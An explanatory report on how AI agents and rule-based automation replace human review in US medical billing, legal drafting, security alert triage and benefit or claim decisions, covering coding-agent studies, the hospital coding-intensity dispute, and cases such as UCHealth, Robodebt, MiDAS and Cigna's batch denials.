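# Oversight of high-volume AI automation in billing, legal drafting and security operations

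## The work being automated and what human review did

Hospitals, law firms and security teams process large numbers of similar cases under written rules. Billing offices turn records of care into payment codes under official coding guidelines, litigators prepare filings under court rules, and security analysts work through alerts with response playbooks. This is rule-governed work, meaning that written rules largely determine the right output for each item, whether a claim, a filing or an alert. AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as search, databases or filing systems to carry out multi-step tasks, now perform many of the steps in this work, including some that existed only to check others. Most of the law on the subject and many of the known cases are American.

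Under the older arrangement a person looked at an item before it took effect, or at least was supposed to.

### Three workflows

Billing starts when a medical coder translates a clinician's note into the standard codes that determine payment. US diagnosis codes come from ICD-10-CM, a list of more than 70,000 entries. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a trained coder does this. The coder marks the passages that might justify a code, then looks the terms up in an alphabetical index, where one term can have several codes. Sepsis, for example, is A22.7 under "anthrax" and T81.44 under "postprocedural". Next the coder checks the tabular list, the full hierarchy of codes, because the rules accept only the most specific code that applies. Finally, the coder consults 115 pages of guidelines on matters such as how to choose between codes and how to combine them.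 An inpatient case takes about 30 minutes. The codes then go onto a claim, which the insurer pays, reduces or denies.

Motzfeldt and colleagues built an agent system that copies these steps with four components, all using the same language model with different instructions. In 2025, they judged that no existing approach was ready to replace human coders, but vendors already sell software for that purpose. Pennic (2026), in *Your Health Deploys Fathom Autonomous Medical Coding Platform Across All Service Lines*, relayed a claim that the vendor Fathom's software codes 95.5% of one provider's visits with no human involvement. At about a million visits a year, that would leave about 45,000 for human coders. Another vendor, Innovaccer, designed its product to code about 80% of visits without a person, according to Pennic (2026), in *HIMSS26*. Elion's buyer's guide explains that the software typically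 sends a chart to a human coder when its confidence score falls below a set level or when the chart triggers a rule.

Coders also checked the note as they read it, because a coder who finds no support for a diagnosis can ask the clinician about it. A reviewer at the insurer could then compare the claim with the medical record. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses some commercial insurers of using automated edits to cut payments without looking at the record. The association represents hospitals, which lose money from such cuts, so its account is partisan. But if an insurer does this to claims coded by software, a bill can be coded and paid without anyone comparing it with the record.

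In litigation, a lawyer finds the relevant cases and drafts the argument. Someone, often a junior lawyer or paralegal, then cite-checks the draft by opening each cited case to confirm that it exists, supports the point and remains good law. A lawyer signs the document, and it is filed with the court. Doing the research before drafting gave some protection against invented cases, since a lawyer who cites only what the research turned up is unlikely to cite a case that does not exist. A language model that drafts from memory removes that protection because it can hallucinate, meaning it presents invented content as real.

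Software can restore part of the cite-check. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matched each kind of legal mistake to a way to catch it. Her employer, the non-profit Free Law Project, runs a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million on file and flags those it cannot find. Commercial databases can show that a later court overturned a case. It is harder to catch a real case cited for something it never held, and for that Hicks recommends reading carefully. Spotting an argument that concedes too much takes a lawyer who knows the client.

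Security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, work in five steps, which Hubbard (2026) lists as collect, detect, triage, investigate and respond. Software has long done the first two, gathering logs and raising an alert when activity matches a detection rule. An analyst then triaged the alert, deciding whether to close it, investigate it or escalate it to someone more senior. Investigation meant reconstructing what had happened on the machine or account, and response meant acting on the findings, for instance by cutting a laptop off from the network. AI agents now do the triage and investigation, and sometimes the response.

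Security operations centers (SOCs) differ in how much human review they keep. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reported that 57% of teams using AI still have a person review every verdict before an alert closes, while 40% have senior analysts spot-check a sample (teams could give both answers). It also found that 57% limit the AI to triage or recommendations, 30% let it carry out low-risk response actions on its own, and 13% also let it carry out medium-risk ones. These percentages are based on roughly 100 teams, and Kohgadai's employer, Prophet Security, sells AI for SOCs.

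### Adoption in 2026

Most of the adoption figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. For billing, the market research firm Eliciting Insights, which helps companies bring products to market, polled executives at 120 US health systems. It found that 36% used AI for coding, 43% to improve clinical documentation and 68% to take clinical notes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). The consultancy Oliver Wyman, which sells advice to the same industry, surveyed more than 200 decision-makers at US providers. Crosson, Greenwald and colleagues wrote in *AI in revenue cycle is delivering results across healthcare* that 20% to 40% reported broad use, depending on the billing step. KLAS, which researches the health software market, was more reserved about fully autonomous coding. In *Autonomous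 Coding 2025*, Seamons and Blauer (2025) described an early market whose customers saw real benefits but consistently reported missing functions.

In law, 8am (2026), which sells payment and practice-management software to law firms, found that 69% of legal professionals use general-purpose generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier, and that 43% of firms have no AI policy. The survey reached more than 1,300 people in September and October 2025, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), so its figures are more than a year old. *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), published in June by Bloomberg Law, which sells legal research tools, drew on responses from more than 700 lawyers. These totals count both lawyers who ask a chatbot for an outline and lawyers who file its draft, so they give little idea of how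 many filings go out unread.

The security figures vary most. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had built the tools into a defined workflow. The SANS Institute sells security training, and commercial sponsors support its annual survey. Prophet Security's August survey of 250 people found 40% running AI in the security operations centre. A Ponemon Institute survey of 649 North American practitioners, conducted for the AI company Crogl and reported by CIO Dive, found that 62% of organisations had adopted some AI. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap, since machine learning has been part of security products for years and respondents may differ on whether to count it.

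### The case for automating

People also make mistakes in this work. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the diagnosis codes professional coders assigned in a standard research dataset include conditions the clinical notes never mention. Fathom's customer reported 96.3% accuracy with human-led coding and 98.3% with the software, which would cut the error rate by more than half. Those figures come from a deployment announcement and deserve some caution, but they are plausible. Even McGuireWoods, a law firm that warns healthcare providers about the legal risks of AI billing, says well-monitored tools may improve consistency and reduce certain human errors.

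Medical coders are also in short supply. TechTarget cites a US shortage of up to 30% and reports that UC Davis Health, a California hospital system, struggles to fill fully remote coding jobs at California salaries. UC Davis uses AI to support its coders and has not replaced them.

Security teams have the strongest case for automation. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, describes an organisation that receives 4,500 alerts a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 750 hours, the work of nearly 94 analysts on eight-hour shifts without a break. The median respondent in Prophet Security's survey receives far fewer alerts, about 100 a day, but a median investigation takes about 45 minutes. Investigating every alert would still take 75 hours a day, the work of more than nine analysts, and 35% of the security operations centres in the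 survey have fewer than ten.

So teams leave many alerts uninvestigated. Prophet Security's respondents leave an average of 28% uninvestigated, and the Ponemon survey for Crogl implies 63%. Both companies sell products meant to solve this problem, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that neither is close to zero. In the Prophet survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to pose a risk of data exposure, downtime or business disruption.

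There is less evidence of efficiency gains in legal work. Bloomberg Law, summing up its own survey, called AI "not an efficiency bombshell". The better argument for AI legal drafting concerns people who represent themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer. Without an AI draft, they may have no help at all.

The amount of human review that automation replaces therefore varies widely from item to item. An agent that examines an alert nobody would have opened replaces none, while one that codes an inpatient stay replaces half an hour of a trained person's attention, which served purposes beyond catching mistakes.

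### Four jobs in one step

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticizes policymakers who require a human in an automated process but rarely specify that person's role. It lists nine possible roles, some of which have little to do with accuracy, such as slowing the process down or preserving someone's job. Four roles matter most for billing, filings and alerts, and they match the paper's categories closely but not exactly.

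The most obvious function of human review is to catch mistakes. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency let a system named MIDAS accuse people of fraud without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong, which is still dreadful but less than half the rate. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap is not a clean measure of what reviewers contributed.

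A reviewer may also notice that a rule is bad. The paper's nearest category is bias correction, where an output fits the data behind it but reflects a bias that society rejects. In a billing office or a SOC, the problem is usually more mundane. An analyst who closes the same false positive (a harmless event flagged as a threat) for the fortieth time asks someone to fix the detection rule. A coder sees that a new note template puts the same diagnosis into every chart. Each item may look fine on its own, and seeing the pattern takes someone who has handled many of them and grown annoyed or suspicious. If an agent quietly closes the false positives, analysts no longer get annoyed and probably won't ask for a fix.

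Human reviewers also handle cases that the rules don't cover. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. Similarly, a security playbook may treat all midnight logins from abroad alike, but an analyst who knows that a colleague is travelling interprets that colleague's login differently.

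The last function of human review is to make someone accountable for the decision. When a lawyer signs a filing, the court knows whom to hold accountable for it. Crootof and colleagues accept this as legitimate when the person has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. A person without those becomes what Elish and Hwang, whom they cite, named a "liability sponge", someone who is blamed for an outcome they could not have changed.

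Removing the human reviewer ends all four jobs, but people usually argue for it by comparing accuracy, as with Fathom's 96.3% against 98.3%, which bears only on the first job. Software could be more accurate than the coders and still leave nobody to question the template. An organisation can also fool itself by keeping a person to sign off work without reading it, which preserves little more than a name on the document.

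### Scattered and systematic error

Error rates also don't measure whether the errors are related. For example, a billing office might handle 10,000 claims a day and get 1% of them, or 100 claims, wrong by $50 each.

If the mistakes are scattered, they come from many unrelated slips, and about as many bills are too low as too high. Over 250 working days the office makes 25,000 errors, which largely cancel out. The net error would typically be around $8,000 in one direction or the other ($50 times the square root of 25,000). Individual patients still get wrong bills, but neither the office nor the insurers gain much overall.

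Now suppose the errors are systematic, so that one cause repeats in every item of the same kind. For example, the software might take a stock phrase in one clinic's notes as evidence of a longer visit than took place. All 100 errors would then be overcharges, and the year's total would be $1.25 million. The office-wide error rate would still be 1%, which would not show that the rate for that clinic's visits may be 100%.

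People also make systematic errors, such as when a whole department learns a guideline from the same faulty memo. But coders in a department have varied habits, and one of them may object. A single model with a single set of instructions treats every claim the same way. This consistency also makes an error easier to fix once someone notices it, because one correction stops it everywhere and the office can search its records for every affected claim.

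Yock and colleagues found a clear failure in CodeSeeker, the released version of the system that Motzfeldt and colleagues built. On a general sample of hospital discharge summaries, it scored between 0.48 and 0.61, depending on how rare the codes were, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On codes for injuries and their external causes, the same system with the same underlying model never scored above 0.027. The guidelines call for companion codes in these cases, such as one for the place where the injury happened. Yock and colleagues traced the failure to the system's fixed sequence of steps, which could not bring up those codes.

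CodeSeeker's fault leaves codes off, but a fault that adds codes can be harder for a provider to spot because the provider still gets paid. Some vendors advertise "clean claim" rates above 98%, meaning that insurers almost always accept the claims without correction. McGuireWoods points out that acceptance does not prove the coding was correct. If an overcharge gets past the insurer's automated edits, each claim that repeats it also counts as clean.

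## Medical coding: how errors enter bills

Coding software makes two kinds of mistake. It omits codes that belong on the bill and adds codes that the patient's record does not support. Recent experiments show fairly precisely where in an agent's work each kind arises.

### How a coding agent works

In a study published in September 2026, Yock and colleagues gave a language model medical coding tools and let it decide when to use each one. Several tools search for codes, in the alphabetical index and in separate tables for drugs, tumours and external causes of injury. Another opens a code's full entry in the tabular list, including the rules attached to it. The model can also look up sections of the official guidelines. It submits its final codes through a tool that rejects any code the model's searches did not return, which keeps out invented codes.

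In one test case, a patient had pain in the lower right abdomen, and the discharge note gave two possible diagnoses, colitis and acute appendicitis. The agent searched the index for both and browsed the appendicitis codes until it found the one for a case without peritonitis. It then looked up the guideline on uncertain diagnoses, under which hospitals code both possibilities for an inpatient as if the doctors had confirmed them. It left out the swollen lymph nodes and the raised white-cell count because they were part of the inflammation. It also added sleep apnoea from the patient's medical history, and finished the whole case in 80 seconds.

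The hospital's coders had recorded colitis and appendicitis but not sleep apnoea, so the agent's third code, for sleep apnoea, counted as an error. Yock and colleagues thought this code was defensible. A past condition belongs on the claim only if it affected care during the stay, and coders can disagree about whether it did.

Researchers usually score coding software by micro-F1, which combines precision (the share of submitted codes that match the reference codes) with recall (the share of reference codes that the software submitted). They add up the correct codes (TP), the wrongly added codes (FP) and the missed codes (FN) over all the notes in a test, and then calculate:

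$$\text{micro-F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A perfect score is 1. The codes for the patient with abdominal pain score 4/5, or 0.8, because two are correct, one is wrongly added and none are missing. The formula weights every code equally, regardless of its value on the bill.

### What agents miss and what they add

The general test used 150 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. Yock and colleagues sorted notes into three groups by each note's rarest code and drew 50 from each group, so that common codes would not dominate the result. A second test used 153 notes on injuries and their external causes, which need several linked codes.

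The study compared three systems. PLM-ICD is a classifier that predicts codes from the note using patterns in past coding, without looking anything up. CodeSeeker follows a fixed sequence of steps, and the free agent chooses its own. For the scores below, CodeSeeker and the free agent both ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Micro-F1 | Classifier | Fixed workflow | Free agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test, rare codes | 0.227 | 0.560 | 0.354 |
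| General test, uncommon codes | 0.471 | 0.483 | 0.425 |
| General test, common codes | 0.656 | 0.607 | 0.577 |
| Linked codes, rare | 0.256 | 0.010 | 0.276 |
| Linked codes, uncommon | 0.375 | 0.027 | 0.363 |
| Linked codes, common | 0.435 | 0.013 | 0.280 |

No system did best in every comparison. CodeSeeker was far ahead on rare codes in the general test. The free agent recovered much of what CodeSeeker lost on linked codes, but the classifier matched or beat the free agent on most of those codes. The classifier had an advantage because it had trained on the same hospital's records and could learn its coders' habits. Some of the reference codes have no support in the notes, so a system that has learned those habits may get credit for repeating the coders' mistakes.

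The free agent missed 71% to 76% of the linked codes. Yock and colleagues traced the misses step by step and found that 66% to 86% of the missing codes, depending on the type of code, had never appeared in any search results. A note might mention a fall but not where it happened, so nothing in the text prompts a search for a place code. The agent often failed to search for one even though its instructions told it to add a place code to every injury, using the code for an unspecified place if necessary.

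Wrongly added codes arise later in the process. The agent had checked between 74% and 95% of them in the tabular list before submitting them. This check confirms that a code exists and brings up its rules, but whether the patient had the condition and whether it affected the stay must be judged from the note. A filter for invalid codes will therefore catch few of these errors.

With Claude Opus 4.6, 44% of the submitted codes did not match the reference. That figure overstates the true error rate by an unknown amount, because the reference codes are noisy and some mismatches are judgement calls, like the sleep apnoea. Human coders would not score perfectly either. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* (Chen, Hsu and Chen, 2026) cites research in which coders' agreement on complex cases was as low as 60% to 80%.

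The models are also out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer generations since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the two best-known models in the study, and the newer ones would probably score higher with the same tools. The choice of model matters, as CodeSeeker's score on rare codes fell from 0.560 to 0.341 when GPT-5.2 replaced Claude Opus 4.6. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a hospital can buy today. The study's explanation of the errors may stay accurate for longer, since even a much better model cannot submit a linked code that it never looks for.

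### Coders working with AI

Those tests did not involve people. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed ten certified coding specialists at one medical centre in Taiwan for 13 weeks in late 2024. Each week, the trial assigned every coder either to code manually or to use one of three AI models that suggested codes. The specialists coded 10,688 usable discharge summaries, and all three models made them significantly faster on average.

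PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, although its F1 on the trial's summaries was 0.53, against 0.75 for BioMistral, the most accurate model. The third model also saved time, with an F1 of only 0.22. Coders may have quickly rejected bad suggestions, or they may have accepted some that they should have rejected. According to the abstract, accuracy held up, but the results include only scores for the models, with no comparison of the coders' accuracy with and without them. The trial therefore does not show whether the faster bills were as accurate.

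The time savings are also somewhat uncertain. The coders knew when they had AI help. Their use of it rose from 37% of summaries in October to 91% in December, so practice and seasonal workload may have affected the comparison. The trial ended early because Taiwan switched to a new version of the code list.

Dai and colleagues' tests outside the trial are more worrying for a hospital that plans to buy a model trained elsewhere. BioMistral's F1 dropped from 0.78 on its home hospital's test records to 0.62 at a second Taiwanese hospital, where doctors organised their notes differently. The models had also trained on records from 2019 to 2021 and could not produce some codes that became important later, such as the one for a personal history of COVID-19. This is a systematic error, because the model would omit the code for every such patient until someone retrained it.

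*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) had coders' accuracy as one of its main outcomes. Fifteen coders in Norway and Sweden each coded the same 20 discharge summaries, ten long and ten short. They had AI suggestions for ten of the summaries and worked without them on the other ten. The suggestions cut the median time on long summaries by 123 seconds, or 46%, but made no clear difference on short ones.

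With AI, accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on long notes and from 60% to 70% on short ones, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. For long notes, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 11 percentage points to a gain of 20. The task was also easier than ordinary coding in one respect, because the tool covered only 415 codes for digestive diseases and offered five to seven suggestions at a time. A single senior coder set the reference answers.

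Both trials give decent evidence that AI suggestions save coders time, at least on longer records, but neither shows that they make bills more accurate. Human accuracy is not high everywhere, though. Chomutare and colleagues note that junior doctors do much of the coding in Scandinavia, and that Norway's auditor general found that up to 40% of main diagnoses for lung disease were wrong in a selection of records from 2017.

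### What an error costs

US hospitals usually receive a fixed payment for an inpatient stay, set by the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG). A secondary diagnosis, meaning a condition other than the main reason for the stay, can move the stay into a higher-paying group if it counts as a complication. Many codes don't affect the group, so the number of errors is a poor measure of the money involved.

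Chen and colleagues first measured how expensive the stays involving each code were. They divided the average payment weight of stays that include the code by the average for all stays, which gave an index ranging from 0.52 to 28.17. An error in an expensive stay does not necessarily change the payment much, so they also took 20 codes, removed each one from the stays where it was a secondary diagnosis, and worked out the payment group again. Only six of the 20 codes ever changed the US payment group when removed.

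Stays coded for pneumonia caused by a ventilator had more than eight times the average payment weight, yet removing the code from 114 stays didn't change the payment group of any of them, probably because other codes or procedures had already put those patients in a high group. Removing D62, the code for anaemia after acute blood loss, changed the group in 8.6% of 1,565 stays, although stays with D62 had less than half the average payment weight of the pneumonia stays.

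Suppose software wrongly adds the anaemia code D62 to 1,000 stays, and 8.6% of them move to a higher-paying group as a result. If each move is worth $5,000, the hospital receives $430,000 too much for those 86 stays. The same number of wrong pneumonia codes might bring in nothing extra, but they would still leave false and fairly alarming entries in patients' records. The 8.6% figure comes from a Boston teaching hospital whose patients often have other complications. The share would probably be higher among healthy women who have just given birth, because anaemia may be the only complication on their claims.

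The seriousness of each kind of error also depends on who is judging it. Chen and colleagues' overall risk score gives a wrongly added code half the weight of a missed one. Their reasoning is that a missed code may lose revenue, while an added one brings a risk of audit. An insurer would be unlikely to choose those weights. Additions may also be more repetitive. In tests of six older models, the wrongly added codes came from 3,612 to 4,632 distinct codes, while the missed ones came from more than 7,700. Software that draws its additions from a narrower set is more likely to repeat the same one.

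### The vital-signs rule at UCHealth

Systematic coding errors can occur without AI. UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, used a fixed rule rather than a learned model to bill some emergency visits at the highest level. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with UCHealth, signed in November 2024, gives the government's account.

Hospitals bill Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, for emergency visits using five codes, from 99281 to 99285. The top code is for visits that use the most hospital resources and typically involve severe conditions. From November 2017 to March 2021, UCHealth hospitals automatically billed 99285 for any stay of at least 60 minutes if staff had checked the patient's vital signs more times than the number of hours the patient spent in the department. The rule took no account of how ill the patient was, so someone with a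 sprained ankle who spent two hours there and had three checks would have qualified.

According to the government, UCHealth had repeated warnings about the rule. Its coding staff and patients complained, the staff numerous times. UCHealth responded to patients individually but did not change the rule. Reports from the federal agency that runs Medicare also consistently listed UCHealth as a "High Outlier" for its use of the top code.

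UCHealth paid $23 million, including $11.5 million in restitution, to settle the government's allegations under the False Claims Act, a federal law against false claims for public money. UCHealth did not admit liability, and the government did not concede that its claims were unfounded. The payment included $3.91 million for Timothy Sanders, the whistleblower who filed the case in 2021.

If the government's account is right, the coders noticed a bad rule but lacked the power to change it. Answering complaints one by one left the cause in place for the next patient. A hospital could have a person review every AI-coded claim and still repeat this failure.

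People could at least read the rule. A model trained on UCHealth's old bills might learn to associate frequent checks with the top code and produce similar claims. Coders would have no written rule to object to, so someone would have to find the pattern in the bills.

### The dispute over coding intensity

Insurers believe they have found such a pattern in coding intensity, meaning how many diagnoses hospitals record for similar patients, and how severe those diagnoses are. In 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, published two analyses of it. The association's members pay these bills, so it has a financial interest in the findings.

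The first analysis, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, March 2026), covered inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025. It compared hospitals where the share of maternity stays with the anaemia code D62 had grown by more than 30% with all other hospitals. In the high-growth group, that share rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share of stays with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the other hospitals, the D62 share rose from 7.9% to 8.2% and the transfusion share stayed at 1.1%. The association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Costs*, put the nationwide spending that "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding at about $2.3 billion, most of it for outpatients.

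The second analysis, released in September, put the estimated extra cost to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, at $942 million (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of it. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33%. The association suggested that software is good at finding diagnoses that "may be derived from single laboratory values" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*).

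Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association points to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler care out of hospitals, and adds that coding guidelines have changed. It also reports that the case-mix index, its measure of how ill patients are, rose roughly 5% from 2019 to 2024. Software vendors argue that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). A provider-side expert told HFMA (2026) much the same about the March findings.

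The case-mix index is weak evidence in the hospitals' favour. It averages payment weights that depend on the codes hospitals submit, so it goes up if hospitals record more complications for the same patients. Ageing does not explain the maternity figures well either, since it would be odd for new mothers to become so much sicker at only one group of hospitals. Better record-keeping is a more plausible defence. The high-growth hospitals started at about half the rate of the rest, as one would expect if they had been missing real cases, but their rate kept rising past 8%.

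### What the claims data cannot settle

When a new anaemia code appears on a claim, the hospital may be recording a real complication that it used to overlook. Or software may have found a low blood count that did not affect the patient's care, or the patient may not have met the clinical criteria. The code is the same in all three cases, so reviewers can tell them apart only by checking the medical record.

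The spending estimates have the same problem. For the March analysis, Wennberg and colleagues compared actual spending with what insurers would have paid if the share of complex stays had remained at its earlier level. If complex cases rise from 50% to 55% of 1,000 stays, and a complex stay costs $5,000 more, the method counts 50 × $5,000, or $250,000, as the cost of greater coding intensity, whether the extra 50 patients were sicker, better documented or wrongly coded. This is a reasonable estimate of how much more insurers paid because the codes changed, but not of overbilling. The same caution seems to apply to the $942 million, since Niasse described it as a comparison with 2023.

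Transfusion is only a rough test of the diagnosis, so a missing transfusion does not show that a particular code is wrong. Wennberg and colleagues chose it because claims record it reliably, but doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron, and a secondary diagnosis can be legitimate without a transfusion. Even at the hospitals where coding barely changed, about 8% of maternity stays included the diagnosis and about 1% a transfusion, so at least six in seven women with the code did not receive one.

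Anaemia coding at high-growth hospitals rose 8.3 points, but transfusions rose only 0.4 points. If the added cases had needed transfusions as often as cases elsewhere, transfusions should have risen about 1.2 points. The added cases were probably milder on average, or some of them were not real cases.

Wennberg and colleagues describe an audit by one Blue Cross insurer that gives more direct evidence of bad codes. At one hospital system, the share of maternity stays with the anaemia code rose from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The insurer reviewed maternity cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met established clinical criteria. If the reviewed cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of maternity stays had a supported diagnosis and more than 18.8% had an unsupported one. Better record-keeping does not easily explain this. However, the insurer chose an extreme outlier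 and judged the cases itself, and the published account does not give the number of cases or the criteria. The audit is strong evidence of bad coding at that hospital system, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate at others.

It is even less certain that AI caused the change. Wennberg and colleagues rely on timing, the kinds of diagnosis involved and public announcements by hospitals and vendors, and do not compare hospitals that adopted AI with those that did not. They also cite earlier research that found hospitals billing for more severe cases between 2012 and 2019, well before generative AI, when human coders did the work. However, vendors market these tools partly as a way to raise revenue, and one advertises an extra $13,000 a year per clinician from its note-taking software. It would be surprising if such tools had no effect on coding, but the claims data cannot show how much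 of the increase they caused.

Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that "there may be an element of correct coding there" (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). But she thought upcoding, or billing for more than the care or record supports, was the more likely explanation for the differences between similar hospitals. That seems right for the most extreme hospitals, but both sides could be partly correct about the total. Insurers agreed their prices when hospitals recorded fewer complications, so they can end up paying more for the same care even if every added code is accurate.

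Two kinds of evidence would narrow the dispute. If researchers knew when each hospital started using its coding software, they could compare changes before and after that date with changes at hospitals that had not yet started. Clinicians who work for neither side could also review a random sample of charts without knowing whether software had suggested the codes.

### Why a clean claim can be wrong

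Billing offices can more easily track the "clean claim" rate that some vendors advertise. It is useful for running the office, since every rejected claim means more work and a later payment. But it is a poor measure of correct coding, because an insurer's automated edits mostly use only the information on the claim. They can catch a missing field, an invalid code or two codes that should not appear together. An unsupported diagnosis with a valid code will usually pass, because the evidence against it is in the patient's record.

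The clean claim rate does not measure whether the codes in accepted claims are correct. If an office submits 10,000 claims and insurers accept 9,800, its rate is 98%, even if 500 of the accepted claims include a diagnosis that the patient did not have. Finding and fixing the fault would not change the rate. The rate also would not reveal 500 missed codes, since an insurer has little reason to return a bill for being too low.

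For more than three years, Medicare and the military's health programme paid claims from UCHealth that the government later called false. A billing office that judged its coding by whether insurers paid would have seen nothing wrong with these claims.

The rejection rate becomes more misleading if an office uses it to improve its software. The office learns from rejections which errors insurers catch, and fixes those. Overcharges that insurers miss go uncorrected, so they make up a growing share of the remaining errors. To find them, someone has to compare finished claims with the medical records. A rejected claim may also contain no error, because an insurer's software can reject a claim that the record fully supports.

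## Automated claim denials and debt notices

Insurers have auditors, claims data and a financial reason to investigate when a hospital overcharges them, but a patient whose claim is wrongly denied by an insurer's software may not know that the decision was wrong or that software was involved. The insurer keeps the money and usually learns of the mistake only if the patient appeals. Government agencies that use software to reclaim benefits are in much the same position, because a wrongful debt looks like any other recovery in their accounts until someone objects.

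### What appeals reveal about errors

Few people challenge these decisions. According to federal data cited by Rogin for PBS News Hour, insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. An appeal takes time, paperwork and often a doctor's help, so someone who is ill or owes a few hundred dollars may sensibly decide to pay.

Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, patients appeal 50 of the denials, and the insurer reverses 40. Those 40 are known errors, but it is unknown how many of the other 9,950 denials were wrong. The data therefore do not support either the 80% error rate that a critic might infer or the 0.4% rate that the insurer might prefer to report.

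The missing number is the share of wrongly denied patients who appeal. Call it $a$, and assume that the insurer decided all 50 appeals correctly. Then:

$$\text{wrong denials} = \frac{40}{a}$$

| Share of wrongly denied patients who appeal | Wrong denials | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 400 | 4% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 20% |
| 0.5% | 8,000 | 80% |

Every row fits the same 50 appeals and 40 reversals. The 80% reversal rate equals the error rate for all denials only if patients with good and bad cases are equally likely to appeal. Patients with good cases probably appeal more often because their doctors are more willing to help. The reversal rate therefore usually overstates that error rate, but appeals data cannot show by how much.

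The appeal decisions may themselves be wrong. An insurer can uphold a bad denial, and once the doctor sends a missing document, it can reverse a denial that was reasonable at the time.

Low appeal rates also make systematic errors hard to spot. If one rule wrongly denies 1,000 claims a month and patients appeal 0.2% of them, the insurer receives two appeals. Different reviewers may each pay a claim and close the file, and the rule will deny another 1,000 the next month.

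### Debt notices in Australia and Michigan

Governments learned this at great expense in the 2010s from systems that used fixed rules and no modern AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Unless a person supplied better evidence, the scheme spread their annual income from tax records evenly over the year. But the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight.

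Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and correctly claim benefits in the second half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, so the benefits look like overpayments. Under the older process, staff would normally have investigated the mismatch, for example by contacting the employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do that work themselves, and some had to find payslips from years earlier.

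The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, had already ruled in 2017 that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at his level, so most other recipients never heard of them. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato.

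The government refunded about A$751 million and paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2021 settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after a royal commission uncovered more evidence of what officials knew.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, its fraud-detection system. When an employer's quarterly wage report did not match what a claimant had reported, the system could spread the wages evenly across the quarter. Someone who had worked for only part of the quarter would appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits. MiDAS sent an online questionnaire and counted a missing reply as a sign of fraud, although many recipients had stopped claiming and no longer checked their online accounts. The agency demanded the benefits back, with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

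The system wrongly accused around 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. After claimants' lawyers sued and federal officials raised concerns, the agency reviewed its old cases and found that 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong. This figure is far more informative than a reversal rate because the review also covered people who had not appealed. Michigan refunded about $21 million and later agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

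### Cigna's batch denials

A US health insurer can spend a few hundred dollars having a nurse and a doctor examine a claim before denying it, so paying for cheap tests used to make more sense. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, avoided this expense with an automated system named PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis.

PxDx is a list of tests and procedures matched to the illnesses for which Cigna considers them acceptable. Software flags claims that do not match the list. According to former employees, company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

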